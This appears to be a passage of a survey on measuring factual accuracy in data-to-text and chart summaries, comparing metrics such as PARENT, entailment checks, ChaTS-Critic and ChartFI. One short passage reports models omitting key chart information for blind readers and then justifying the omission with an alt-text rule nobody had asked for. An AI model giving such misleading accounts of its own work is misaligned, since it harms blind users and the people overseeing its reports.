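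The correct paraphrase has by far the lowest score because it shares no four-token sequence with the reference, and PARENT replaces the resulting zero with 0.00001. BLEU pools its counts over the test set, which hides such zeros, but PARENT scores each text separately. One shared sequence would have raised the score to about 0.4, still below the scores of all the wrong sentences. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that their weights don't account for paraphrases of the table, and suggest using learned word similarities where this matters. That could link "Q3" to "third quarter", but it might also score wrong numbers too leniently, as BERTScore does.

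Calculated values are a problem for both kinds of score. A summary could correctly give the year's revenue as 195 million or wrongly give it as 185 million. Neither number is in the table or the reference, so PARENT would score the two sentences the same. An extractor would find no record for either total unless someone added totals to the table.

Researchers without reference texts can use PARENT-T, a variant that compares the summary only with the table. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes both its precision and recall as depending entirely on the table's words. This removes the problem of bad references but also the safeguard against copying, so by that definition the bare list "40 55 30 70" would get a perfect score.

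## Checking statements by inference, questions and trained detectors

PARENT and the extraction scores barely change when a summary reports that revenue fell when it actually rose, because they only match values and words. Other methods use neural networks to judge whether whole statements agree with the data. On short texts, these methods detect omissions well but added content poorly. The best automatic detector in a 2021 competition found 69% of the errors that careful annotators had marked in basketball summaries.

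### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second follows from the first. Networks trained for natural language inference take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither ("neutral"). Dušek and Kasner checked descriptions of data with such a network, a version of RoBERTa, without training it further. Since it only reads text, they first turned each record into a short sentence with a template.

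In their example, the data has two records about a place called Blue Spice: it is a pub, and it is in the riverside area. A system wrote "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The method makes three comparisons:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 | Omission |
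| The system's text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | No error |
| Both facts together | The system's text | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 | Hallucination |

The first two comparisons check whether the text supports each fact separately, so they show which fact is missing. The third checks whether all the facts together support the text, because a single sentence can combine several facts. It correctly fails because the data doesn't mention children, but it gives one result for the whole text and doesn't show which words are unsupported.

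A comparison passes only if entailment is the most likely of the three relations. The method treats "neutral" and "contradiction" the same, so it can't separate intrinsic hallucinations from extrinsic ones. The example also suggests that the network doesn't reliably distinguish "neutral" from "contradiction", since it gave contradiction a probability of 0.87 even though the text doesn't rule out that Blue Spice is a pub.

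A wrong value usually fails the entailment check in both directions. If the table gives fourth-quarter revenue as 70 million and the summary says 90 million, neither statement entails the other, so the method would report both an omission and a hallucination where an annotator would mark one wrong number. Unlike PARENT, the method can also catch "fell" in place of "rose" if the network compares the two figures correctly.

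Dušek and Kasner tested the method on 13,230 outputs from the E2E competition, using the handcrafted script's labels as the standard. Both the method and the script labeled each text as correct, incomplete, hallucinated, or both incomplete and hallucinated. They agreed on 91% of the texts when the method used eight handwritten templates, one per attribute. With one general template ("The [attribute] of [entity] is [value]"), agreement fell to 85%.

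The method's confidence score for each of 2,230 WebNLG texts was the lowest entailment probability found for that text. The score's Spearman correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR. Unlike BLEU and METEOR, the method needs no reference texts.

Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 disagreements between their method and the comparison labels from each dataset, and judged their method correct in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG ones. The E2E labelling script had not recognised "for all the family" as meaning family-friendly. The network also made mistakes, such as treating "adult only" as a hallucination when the data described a restaurant as not family-friendly. On WebNLG, some of the templates that the researchers had extracted from training texts produced bad sentences. The nationality template "[person] was [value]" works for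 "French" but not for "United States". The method's true accuracy is probably higher than the raw figures, though the researchers were judging their own method, and a review of disagreements can't find mistakes that the method and the labels share.

Measured against expert labels, the method chose the right one of the four labels for 97.8% of 400 outputs from the neural system TGen, and the script did so for 99.5%. On 200 human-written texts, the method was right 60% of the time and the script 82%. Both work much better on a generator's repetitive wording than on people's varied wording, so their accuracy on TGen may not carry over to systems that write more freely.

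### Why the omission check fails when a summary has to choose

The omission check treats every record as required, so it would flag nearly all of a game's 628 records as missing from a professional basketball summary. An entailment network can detect whether a text expresses a fact, but not whether the reader needs it.

Dušek and Kasner suggest checking such summaries only for hallucinations or, if someone has already selected the records, giving the method only those. The second option can make the method report a correct value as a hallucination. Suppose a developer selects the third and fourth quarters of the revenue table, and the system writes that revenue fell from 55 million to 30 million. The 55 million is correct, but the premise no longer contains it, so the method would flag it. A developer could avoid this by using all the records to check for hallucinations and only the selected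 ones to check for omissions.

Length is another obstacle. The hallucination check returns the same result for a 300-word summary whether it contains one error or twenty, and hundreds of records have to fit into one premise. Dušek and Kasner tested only short texts and left longer ones to future work.

### Questions and answers

A person can test a summary by turning its claims into questions and looking up the answers in the table. *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) automates this with two networks, one that writes questions and one that answers them. Given the revenue summary with the wrong figure, the first network might write "What was revenue in the fourth quarter?" with the answer "90 million", and the second would find 70 million in the table. To detect omissions, the method writes questions from the table and answers them from the summary. The score is the average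 similarity between the expected answers and the answers found.

The difficulty was training the networks, because large collections of questions and answers existed for ordinary text but not for most kinds of table. Rebuffel and colleagues made their own in four steps:

1. They trained a network to write questions about text, using SQuAD, an existing collection of questions and answers.
2. They ran it on the reference texts of a data-to-text dataset.
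3. They replaced each reference text with its table but kept the questions and answers.
4. They trained the final networks on these combinations of table, question and answer.

One of their examples concerns the astronomer James Craig Watson, who discovered the asteroid 101 Helena and died of peritonitis. In a garbled output, "james patson" died in California. The method generated the question "Where did james patson die?", found no answer in the data and assigned a score of 0. For a correct output, it generated a question about who discovered 101 Helena, found Watson's name and assigned a score of 1. A developer can read the failed questions to see what went wrong, which a single PARENT score doesn't allow.

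On WebNLG, the score had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. When Rebuffel and colleagues trained the networks on restaurant descriptions instead, the correlation was still 0.72. On WikiBio it was only 0.18, compared with 0.08 for BLEU. The 0.18 was the only statistically significant result for meaning on that dataset, but it is far too weak for judging individual biographies.

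The way the training questions are made may partly explain the poor result. Many WikiBio references contain facts that the table lacks. If a reference calls Michael Dahlquist the drummer of Silkworm, step 3 pairs a question about his band with a table that doesn't name it. The answering network then learns to guess instead of reporting that there is no answer. Comparing answers with BERTScore may be another weakness. Rebuffel and colleagues used it so that "French" could match "France", but it may also give substantial credit when one answer is 90 and the other is 70.

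### Detectors trained on artificial errors

Thomson and colleagues object to extraction scores partly because the extractors' training data contains no hallucinations. Several teams have addressed this by introducing errors into correct pairs of data and text, which gives them as many labelled errors as they need without annotators.

Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, trained a classifier for their data-to-text system DataTuner. They started from the texts in its training set and applied a simple change for each type of error:

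| Label | How the researchers made the example |
|---|---|
| Accurate | They left the text unchanged |
| Omission | They removed the shortest sentence |
| Repetition | They inserted one of the text's sentences a second time |
| Hallucination | They inserted a sentence from another text |
| Value error | They replaced a value with a different one from the same data |

DataTuner generates several candidate texts and ranks those that the classifier labels accurate above the others. To test the classifier, two of the researchers labelled 480 texts by hand. The classifier's labels matched theirs on 87.5% of the WebNLG texts, compared with 73.3% for handwritten rules, and on 89.2% of the texts from a cleaned version of E2E, compared with 75.0%. The rules accepted only 41% of WebNLG's human-written references, partly because they did not recognise variants such as "UK" for "United Kingdom".

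Harkous and colleagues deliberately sampled many inputs on which the classifier and the rules disagreed, so these percentages don't measure how often either would be right on ordinary output. On the disputed cases, the classifier was more accurate than the rules. It scored about 97% on its own artificial WebNLG test, but artificial errors are easier to detect than real ones, because a sentence borrowed from another text is often about a different subject, while a real hallucination may be one plausible word.

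In *FactSpotter*, Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu (2023) trained a smaller network to decide whether a text correctly expresses one given fact. A text's score is the average over all the facts in its input. Most of the wrong training examples keep the text and change the fact. For instance, one pairs a sentence saying that Albert Camus wrote *The Myth of Sisyphus* with a record that names Simone de Beauvoir as the author.

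FactSpotter ranks systems very well. For the 2017 WebNLG competition, its system-level correlation with ratings of meaning was 0.97, compared with 0.76 for BLEU. For the 2020 competition, the correlation was 0.91 with ratings of coverage and 0.96 with ratings of relevance (whether a text describes only what is in the data).

The last result is surprising because FactSpotter only checks for the input facts. If a system adds an invented profit figure to a correct revenue summary, every input fact is still there, and the score should hardly change. The result probably arose because the same systems did badly on everything. Human ratings of relevance and correctness had a correlation of 0.97, so a score that detects only wrong or missing facts would still put the systems in roughly the right order for relevance. A high system-level correlation is therefore not evidence that a method detects additions.

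A newer detector, *XQDT*, reports additions explicitly. It is a language model trained to label each input fact as correct, incorrect or omitted, and to list every extra fact in the text. The scores follow from the counts:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

Suppose the data gives Marie Curie's birthplace, year of birth, field, discovery of radium and year of death. A text has the wrong birthplace, leaves out the year of death and adds that she moved to Paris and married Pierre Curie. Three facts are correct, one is incorrect, one is omitted and two are extra. Precision is 3/6 because the text states six facts, and recall is 3/5 because the data contains five.

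The researchers made most of the training errors by changing the data and leaving the text unchanged. Adding a related fact to the data means the text now omits it, and deleting a fact from the data means the text now contains an extra one. On artificial WebNLG errors, a version with 8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 97% for both omitted and incorrect facts but 79% for extra ones. It can copy an omitted fact from the data, but it has to work out an extra fact from the wording of the text.

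### Ranking values by similarity

*Trainable Ranking Models to Evaluate the Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Neural Generator* (Garneau and Lamontagne, 2021) uses a summary as a search query. It turns the summary and every value in the whole dataset into vectors, then ranks the values by their similarity to the summary. If the summary is good, the values from its own table should come first. If that table has five values, any that fall outside the top five count as omissions, and any values from other tables in the top five count as hallucinations. The method also ranks all the reference texts in the same way and averages the two results.

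The researchers developed it for French-language court records, where summaries rarely repeat the wording of the data. One reference mentions 0.61 grams of cannabis, while the table quotes the law on possessing listed substances. A word-matching search engine ranked the table's value 27th, but the trained network ranked it first.

On WebNLG, the method's correlation with human ratings was 0.92 over ten sources of text, the same as for entailment. For single texts it was only 0.47, against 0.59 for entailment. The method also greatly overestimates error rates. It estimated omissions at 41% and hallucinations at 37% even for the human-written references, and slightly lower rates for some of the competing systems. These rates mostly reflect the ranking network's mistakes, so they don't show what share of values is missing or invented. Similarity also seems a poor way to detect swapped figures,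 since a summary that exchanges 30 and 70 still resembles both values.

### The methods on the same texts

*XQDT* compared several of these methods with human judgements of individual texts. The first two columns of figures give Spearman correlations with human precision and recall scores for a set of WebNLG texts, and the last two use ratings from the 2020 competition.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Precision, 2020 | Recall, 2020 |
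|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-QuestEval | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| FactSpotter | – | 0.87 | – | 0.64 |
| XQDT, 8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

XQDT has a large lead on the first set, but the version in the table was the best of eleven. A version with 14 billion parameters did slightly better on artificial errors, but its correlations on the first set were 0.60 and 0.65, lower than those of the untrained entailment check. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn the patterns of the artificial errors instead of errors in general. On the 2020 ratings, the methods hardly differ.

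The comparison also covered texts from the E2E competition, which crowdworkers had labelled as complete, incomplete or containing additions. The entailment check flagged 90% of the incomplete texts, and 68% of its flags matched the workers' labels. XQDT flagged 83%, and 70% of its flags matched. FactSpotter flagged nearly all the incomplete texts but also most of the good ones, while Data-QuestEval flagged only 14% of the incomplete texts.

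Additions were much harder to detect. The entailment check did best of these methods, but it found only a third of the texts with additions, and fewer than a third of its reports matched the labels. The labels partly explain these results, because the workers barely agreed on what counted as an addition (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 means chance agreement). But the same weakness appears in the artificial tests and in Priyanka and colleagues' tests of prompted language models as checkers.

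### The 2021 accuracy shared task

All the tests so far used short texts that should express every input fact. Thomson and Reiter made a harder test possible with their annotated basketball summaries. They invited other researchers to build error detectors and published the results in September 2021. Each entry had to give the position and category of every error in a text, using the six categories of their annotation protocol (Thomson and Reiter, 2021, *Generation Challenges*). Errors were judged by factual accuracy rather than faithfulness.

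Participants received 60 annotated texts for training, 20 from each of three neural systems. Another 30 texts, ten from each system, remained hidden until the teams had submitted their entries. The annotators had marked 622 errors in them. Four teams took part:

- **Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University** first had a rule-based program write out facts that follow from the game data, in simple sentences. For each sentence of the summary, their system selected the most similar of these simple sentences and gave them to a language model, which marked the wrong words. The team trained the model on artificial errors and on the annotated texts.
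- **The National Institute of Japanese Literature** used handwritten rules for names and other words, with different rules for the beginning, middle and end of a summary. For numbers, a classifier predicted what each one measured, and another tool worked out whom words such as "he" referred to. This was the only entry that also used the human-written reference summaries.
- **Laval University** looked up names and numbers in the tables and used a classifier for the other types of error. One human annotator then corrected the results. The organisers scored the entry with and without the human.
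- **Eurecom** extracted claims such as "18 points", added the missing details, such as the player's name, and turned the result into a database query. It covered mainly numbers, and a few words with a direct equivalent in the data, such as "defeated".

Recall is the share of the errors the annotators marked that an entry found, and precision is the share of the errors it reported that the annotators had also marked. The last three columns give recall by type of error.

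| Entry | Recall | Precision | Names | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval, with one human | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Charles and Pompeu Fabra | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Japanese Literature | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Laval, automatic | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Eurecom | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The best automatic entry clearly improved on relation generation, which had found less than 40% of the wrong names and numbers in an earlier test. Its design probably helped, because the rule-based program did the arithmetic and looked up the values, so the language model mainly had to compare sentences. But someone has to write such a program for every new subject.

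Many of the name errors were also predictable. Of the 317 in the training texts, 162 were teams and 128 were days of the week. They clustered in the last sentence, where the systems guessed the next game. A detector with access to the schedule can catch these errors easily, but similar errors may be rarer in texts on other subjects.

None of the automatic entries found any context errors, such as wording that implies a player belonged to the other team. Laval's entry, in which an annotator worked with the software, found three-quarters of them, but only 40% of the context errors it reported were on the list.

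Laval's combined result is close to what single annotators achieved without software in Thomson and Reiter's protocol, though those annotators had the advantage of having helped to create the list. Still, the software doesn't seem to have made the human more accurate. The organisers do describe the process as much quicker than the full protocol, which needs three annotators for 20 to 30 minutes each.

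### The errors that every automatic entry missed

The automatic entries together found 538 of the 622 errors, or 86%, well above the 69% for the best one. Combining their reports would therefore find more errors, but it would also combine their false alarms. Thomson and Reiter sorted the 84 errors that no automatic entry found by the kind of sentence they occurred in:

| Kind of sentence | Missed errors | What a checker has to do |
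|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27 | Find the right player or value in the table |
| Comparison of teams | 26 | Find or calculate two figures and compare them |
| "The only other…" | 14 | Check a whole team and the preceding text |
| Data from outside the game | 11 | Look up other games or the schedule |
| Groups of players | 6 | Work out who belongs to the group |

The simple statements need no calculation, so the reason every entry missed them is less obvious. In one example, the text gave Buddy Hield 29 points, one assist, one rebound and one steal, but these were Eric Gordon's statistics. A program that looks up Hield will mark the numbers as wrong, whereas the annotators' rule of making the fewest corrections favours changing the name. Some entries may therefore have detected a problem but marked different words from the annotators.

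Comparisons are harder to check because every number can be right while the statement is wrong. One text gave the correct first-quarter score but described the Nets as "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". To find the error, a checker has to match each 28 to a team, compare the two and apply the rule that outscoring an opponent means scoring more. For a claim about the first half, it first has to add up two quarters for each team.

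Checking a claim with "the only other", such as one that Ben McLemore was the only other Net to reach double figures, requires the preceding sentences as well as the whole team's scores. The winning automatic entry checked each sentence separately, so even with perfect data it could not confirm that the summary had already mentioned the other players.

Of the 11 errors that needed outside data, eight involved averages over earlier games and three involved the upcoming schedule. To check an average, a program has to find the right games, extract the same statistic from each and do the calculation. The reasoning is simple, but a detector that receives only one game's table can't do it.

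The group errors included calling players a "duo" when the description didn't fit. A checker has to identify the players from the surrounding text before it can look them up and test the claim against all of them.

Plain numbers made up 33% of all the errors on the list but only 8% of the missed errors. Wrong words, context errors and uncheckable claims made up 30% of the full list and 45% of the missed errors. Thomson and Reiter warn that the missed kinds could become a larger share of all errors as systems learn to avoid the simple ones. If so, the same detector would find a smaller share of the errors in a better system's summaries, and its counts would exaggerate the improvement.

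## Summaries of charts

A model that summarises a chart from its image must first read the values, so a wrong number can come from the reading or from the writing. In a large 2023 study, about four in five generated chart captions contained a factual error. The best models in a May 2026 study got about one statement in 20 wrong, but that study used different charts and a different method of checking.

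### Reading errors and writing errors

Suppose the company publishes its revenue as a bar chart, with axis marks at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 million but no numbers on the bars. The first bar ends at the 40 mark. The second ends three-quarters of the way from 40 to 60, at 55, but a model could easily take it for 50. If the model then writes "Revenue rose to 50 million in the second quarter", it has misread the bar but accurately reported its reading. Another model might read all four bars correctly but make a writing error by giving the second quarter's 55 million as the third quarter's revenue. Someone who sees only the chart and the caption often can't tell whether a model made a reading error or a writing error.

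A chart also limits how precisely a summary can be checked. Nobody can distinguish 55 million from 54.6 million by looking at a bar, so a checker has to allow some tolerance.

Giving a model the data table along with the image helps separate errors in reading the image from other errors. *MatplotAlt* (2025), which describes a tool that writes chart descriptions for blind and visually impaired programmers, reports such a test with GPT-4-turbo on 100 simple charts. With only the image, 20 descriptions had a wrong value and 32 named the wrong category or date for a feature such as the maximum. With the table added, these numbers fell to 4 and 10, so most of the errors came from reading the image.

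### Error types for captions

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, define five main types of factual error. The examples here are invented and refer to the revenue chart:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A number | "Revenue was 60 million in the second quarter" |
| Label | A category, legend entry or other text | "Revenue was lowest in the second quarter" |
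| Trend | The direction of a change or comparison | "Revenue fell in the fourth quarter" |
| Magnitude | The size of a change | "Revenue edged up in the fourth quarter" |
| Out of context | Something that isn't in the chart | "Strong demand lifted revenue in the fourth quarter" |

Out-of-context errors are extrinsic hallucinations, and the other four types contradict the chart. Trend and magnitude errors would both be word errors in Thomson and Reiter's scheme for basketball summaries. Separating them is useful because a chart's main purpose is often to show how things change. Magnitude errors are harder to judge because the range of the axis changes how steep a line looks. None of the five types covers values that the caption omits.

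### Two annotation studies

*VisText* (Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2023) is a dataset of 12,441 bar, line and area charts, each showing a single series of data from the statistics website Statista. A program wrote the sentences about each chart's title and axes, and crowdworkers described its statistics and trends. The dataset provides every chart as an image, a table and a scene graph, which is a text that lists the position and content of the chart's elements.

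The researchers trained captioning models on each format. The models given only the image did worst, with a BLEU score of 0.07, compared with about 0.3 for the others. The image-only models' vision components had been trained on photographs and probably couldn't extract much from a chart.

Tang and colleagues examined 176 captions from a model that used scene graphs. In 86 of 375 statements (23%), the caption named the wrong category or date for a value or trend. In bar charts, the caption was often off by one bar, such as when it attributed the maximum to the second-highest bar. Another 32 statements (9%) had the wrong direction of change, 12 (3%) had a wrong value, and 4 (1%) misjudged how large or steady a trend was. The count of wrong values may be slightly low because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as wrong categories or dates.

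The reported accuracy is 241 of 512 statements, or 47%. The total of 512 seems to include 117 repetitions and 20 nonsensical statements, since adding these to the smaller total of 375 gives 512. Without them, 64% of the statements were accurate.

Huang and colleagues compared six systems on 100 charts from VisText and 100 from the Pew Research Center. Three of the systems (ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart) were trained to caption charts. A fourth used the DePlot network to turn the image into a table, which GPT-4 then described. The other two, GPT-4V and Google's Bard, were general models that read the image directly. Annotators found factual errors in 52% of 5,323 sentences and 82% of 1,187 captions. For GPT-4V and Bard, 81% of captions had an error. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was correct (Fleiss' kappa 0.63).

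The trained networks made fewer errors on the VisText charts, while GPT-4V and Bard made fewer on the Pew charts. The researchers suggest that GPT-4V and Bard relied on the values Pew usually prints on its charts, while the trained networks had learned to estimate values from the axes. This fits the *MatplotAlt* result, but the VisText charts also have a simpler structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of printed values.

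### Hallucinations learned from training captions

Systems can learn to add unsupported details from their training data, so better chart reading would not prevent every error. Many chart datasets take their captions from web pages or research papers, whose writers knew more than the chart shows. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) read 50 human-written summaries from Chart-to-Text, a collection of Statista charts, and found that 20 contained information that wasn't in the chart. Systems trained on such summaries add similar details. One system's summary of a survey about road rage said that all the participants had a valid US driving licence, which the chart didn't mention.

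The researchers tested whether the training texts cause hallucinations by using AutoChart, a dataset whose summaries contain no unsupported statements. They inserted sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, into the summaries at random. They then trained the same network, T5, on each version of the texts. In 50 outputs from each, they found no hallucinations with the original texts and 27 with the altered ones. Only the training texts differed, so this is strong evidence of a causal effect. But the inserted sentences were cruder than the extra details in real captions, and they also made 43 of the 50 outputs repetitive.

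The reverse experiment used an entailment network to delete unsupported sentences from the Statista summaries before training. Outputs with hallucinations fell from 18 to 4 out of 50. In a separate evaluation by 25 people, the share of judgements that reported outside information fell from 38% to 17%. Overlap scores barely reflected the improvement, with BLEU rising from 33.9 to 34.2 and ROUGE-2 falling from 44.8 to 43.7. The cleaning also made the summaries shorter, and 28% of them had only one sentence.

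In *ChartCap*, Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025) replaced the captions instead of filtering them. They collected 565,000 real charts and had language models write new captions using only what the image showed. Each caption had to include specified content for its chart type, such as the highest and lowest values. Judges found that captions from a small model, Phi-3.5-Vision, were more accurate and informative and had fewer hallucinations after the model was trained on this dataset.

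### Recovering the table with ChaTS-Critic

Publishers rarely provide the data table with a chart, so a checker often has only the image. Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi*, propose a score called ChaTS-Critic, which works in three steps:

1. DePlot converts the chart image into a table.
2. A language model, PaLM 2, receives the table and one sentence of the summary, reasons step by step, and decides whether the sentence follows from the table. It repeats this eight times.
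3. A sentence passes if the average of its eight verdicts is above a threshold, and the summary's score is the share of sentences that pass.

With a positive verdict counted as 1 and a negative one as 0, the calculation is:

sentence score = sum of the verdicts / 8

summary score = sentences with a score above 0.75 / all sentences

Here is an invented summary of the revenue chart:

> Revenue fell to 30 million in the third quarter. It rose to 90 million in the fourth.

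If DePlot reads the bars correctly, and PaLM 2 accepts the first sentence all eight times and the second only once, the sentences score 1 and 0.125. Only the first passes, so the summary scores 0.5. But if DePlot misreads the fourth bar as 90 million, both sentences may pass. If it misreads the third bar as 35 million, PaLM 2 may reject a correct sentence.

Ten researchers rated summaries of 60 Statista charts, with one rater per summary. A summary counted as faithful only if the chart supported every sentence. The table shows each score's Pearson correlation with these ratings. The last two rows cover summaries that ChaTS-Critic had chosen as the best of ten candidates.

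| Summaries | ChaTS-Critic | BLEURT | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.62 | 0.17 | – | 0.24 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| PaLM 2, chosen with the original tables | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| PaLM 2, chosen with recovered tables | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

ChaTS-Critic had the highest correlation in every row, even though the researchers picked the cut-off for each of the other scores that best fitted the ratings, which gave those scores an advantage. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 60 charts.

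The raters also found that the charts supported 60% of the sentences in the reference summaries, compared with 75% of those in PaLM 2's summaries. When references contain unsupported sentences, a less faithful system can get a higher BLEU score, as happened on WikiBio. On the full set of Statista charts, a trained network scored 42.5 on BLEU and PaLM 2 scored 14.8, but on ChaTS-Critic the trained network scored 0.66 and PaLM 2 scored 0.89.

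A metric with a moderate correlation can still miss many errors. The published precision and recall figures imply that ChaTS-Critic rejected 67% of the unsupported sentences in the reference summaries, but only 52% of those in PaLM 2's summaries. It wrongly rejected 8% to 9% of the supported sentences.

### Errors in the recovered table

Krichene and colleagues repeated the test with the original tables to see how much DePlot's mistakes mattered. The F1 for identifying supported sentences changed by less than one point. One reason is that some original tables had more decimal places than anyone could read from the chart, and DePlot's rounded values were closer to what the raters saw.

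On one set of summaries, the score separated supported from unsupported sentences less well with the recovered tables than with the original ones. Its AUC, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, was 78.2 with the original tables and 72.5 with the recovered ones. ChaTS-Critic had already used recovered tables to choose the summaries in this set, so a sentence that matched one of DePlot's misreadings had probably passed the check before.

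DePlot was trained on charts similar to those in the test, and it did worse on some other charts. It extracted the values of an Arabic chart in the wrong order, which led to a factually incorrect summary. It also missed the subtitle of a Portuguese chart about preventive treatment in pregnancy, so the summary gave percentages of women without explaining what the percentages measured.

### Judging the image directly

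A checker can also skip the table and compare each sentence with the chart image. Huang and colleagues trained a network called ChartVE to do this, using correct captions and incorrect ones that they made by replacing values with others from the same column, swapping words such as "increase" and "decrease", and pairing charts with captions for other charts. A caption receives the lowest score given to any of its sentences.

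"Do LVLMs Understand Charts?" found that none of the checkers it tested could reliably identify captions with factual errors. It measured each checker's agreement with the annotators' verdicts using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. On captions by GPT-4V and Bard, ChartVE reached 0.18, GPT-4V 0.16, DePlot with GPT-4 0.13, and Bard −0.01. On captions from the other systems, no checker exceeded 0.29.

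Krichene and colleagues also tried models that judged the image directly, and found that recovering the table first worked better. *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, May 2026) compared four methods and reached the opposite conclusion. A multimodal model, which accepts both images and text, either judged the image directly or extracted a table, which a language model then checked by writing code. Each approach used either the original description or a list of separate facts taken from it.

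Direct judging with the original description did best, with an F1 of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. Code that checked separate facts had a recall of only 0.73. Some of its failures came from wrong values in the extracted table and others from faulty logic in the code. Splitting the text into facts also lost detail. For example, "significantly increase" became "increases", so the checker couldn't detect the description's exaggeration of the change.

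The test used only 16 descriptions, which contained 938 points to check. Points about the same chart aren't independent, since one misunderstood legend can make many of them wrong. The different result from 2024 could reflect better multimodal models or harder charts. Heatmaps are the most common chart type in ChartFI, and about two-thirds of its images combine several charts. Recovering a table from a heatmap with hundreds of coloured cells is much harder than recovering four revenue figures.

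### Error rates in 2026

ChartFI contains 896 charts from research papers. Wang and colleagues had seven models describe them and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the descriptions against the images:

faithfulness = 1 − wrong statements / all statements

| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.072 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.065 |
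| Qwen3.5-plus | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.057 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.054 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.045 |

Coverage measures how well a description matches the content of a reference text. The models often confused which colour stood for which category, and they misread bar heights and line positions, especially in charts without printed values. These misreadings led to wrong statements about trends and maxima.

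Six experts rated 80 of the descriptions, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the faithfulness score. Agreement between pairs of experts was 0.86, though each pair compared only six descriptions.

BLEU ranks the seven models in the same order as faithfulness does. This is some evidence for BLEU, but the models differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. The references may also have contributed to the agreement, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first drafts and the two highest-scoring models come from the same families.

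*Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (July 2026) checked only numbers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout described 102 charts and labelled each claim as direct, derived or speculative. For the 76 charts with machine-readable data, a program checked every number in the direct claims and counted it as a match if it was within 2% or 0.5, whichever was larger, of any value in the data. Of 4,210 numbers, 77.5% matched.

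The remaining 22.5% is not an error rate, because the check has the same weaknesses as PARENT. It can reject a correct total because the data don't list it, and accept a value that the caption gives for the wrong category.

Adding text such as a data table or caption to the image raised the share of matches by 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 for Llama 4 Scout, but made no clear difference for Gemini. The models labelled 74% of their claims about a chart's real-world significance as speculative. Most of these would probably count as out-of-context errors under the 2023 definition, but the prompt included an instruction to give this kind of interpretation.

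### Unmentioned peaks

Consider a caption that leaves out the highest bar of the revenue chart:

> Revenue fell from 55 million to 30 million in the third quarter.

A summary of a bar chart that omits important values can still contain none of the five types of error, and it would get full marks from ChaTS-Critic if DePlot read the bars correctly. A system can raise its score by deleting doubtful sentences. Krichene and colleagues' captioning system uses ChaTS-Critic to choose among ten candidates, then deletes the doubtful sentences from the chosen one. Raters considered 57% of the remaining sentences relevant, compared with 69% for PaLM 2 alone. ChaTS-Critic tended to reject complex sentences with several figures, which were often the relevant ones.

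If a caption omits a chart's peak, sighted readers can still see it in the chart, but blind readers may have only the caption. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) reports that two models left out significant information when asked to describe a chart for a blind person. When questioned, the models generated explanations that cited a best practice of keeping alt text (the short image description in a web page's code) brief, although nobody had asked for alt text.

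In the *MatplotAlt* study, annotators marked a description as missing context if it left out information needed to understand the chart, including specific values for its statistics and trends. The table gives the results for 100 VisText charts. VL-T5 is an older network trained on VisText captions.

| System and input | Missing context | No factual errors | No errors of any kind | BERTScore (F1) |
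|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-T5, image and table | 95 | 59 | 3 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-turbo, image | 30 | 19 | 10 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4-turbo, image and table | 10 | – | 33 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4-turbo, image, table and template description | 1 | 57 | 50 | 0.89 |

VL-T5 has the best BERTScore and the most descriptions without factual errors, but mostly because it leaves out the values. A blank description would also have counted as free of factual errors. Many of the human-written captions in VisText would also fail a check for missing context, which helps explain why a model trained on them omits so much.

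ChartFI's coverage is one of two automatic scores that are sensitive to omissions. It is computed by extracting facts from the description and from a reference, then matching those with similar content. The score is the F1 of precision (the share of the description's facts that match) and recall (the share of the reference's facts that match).

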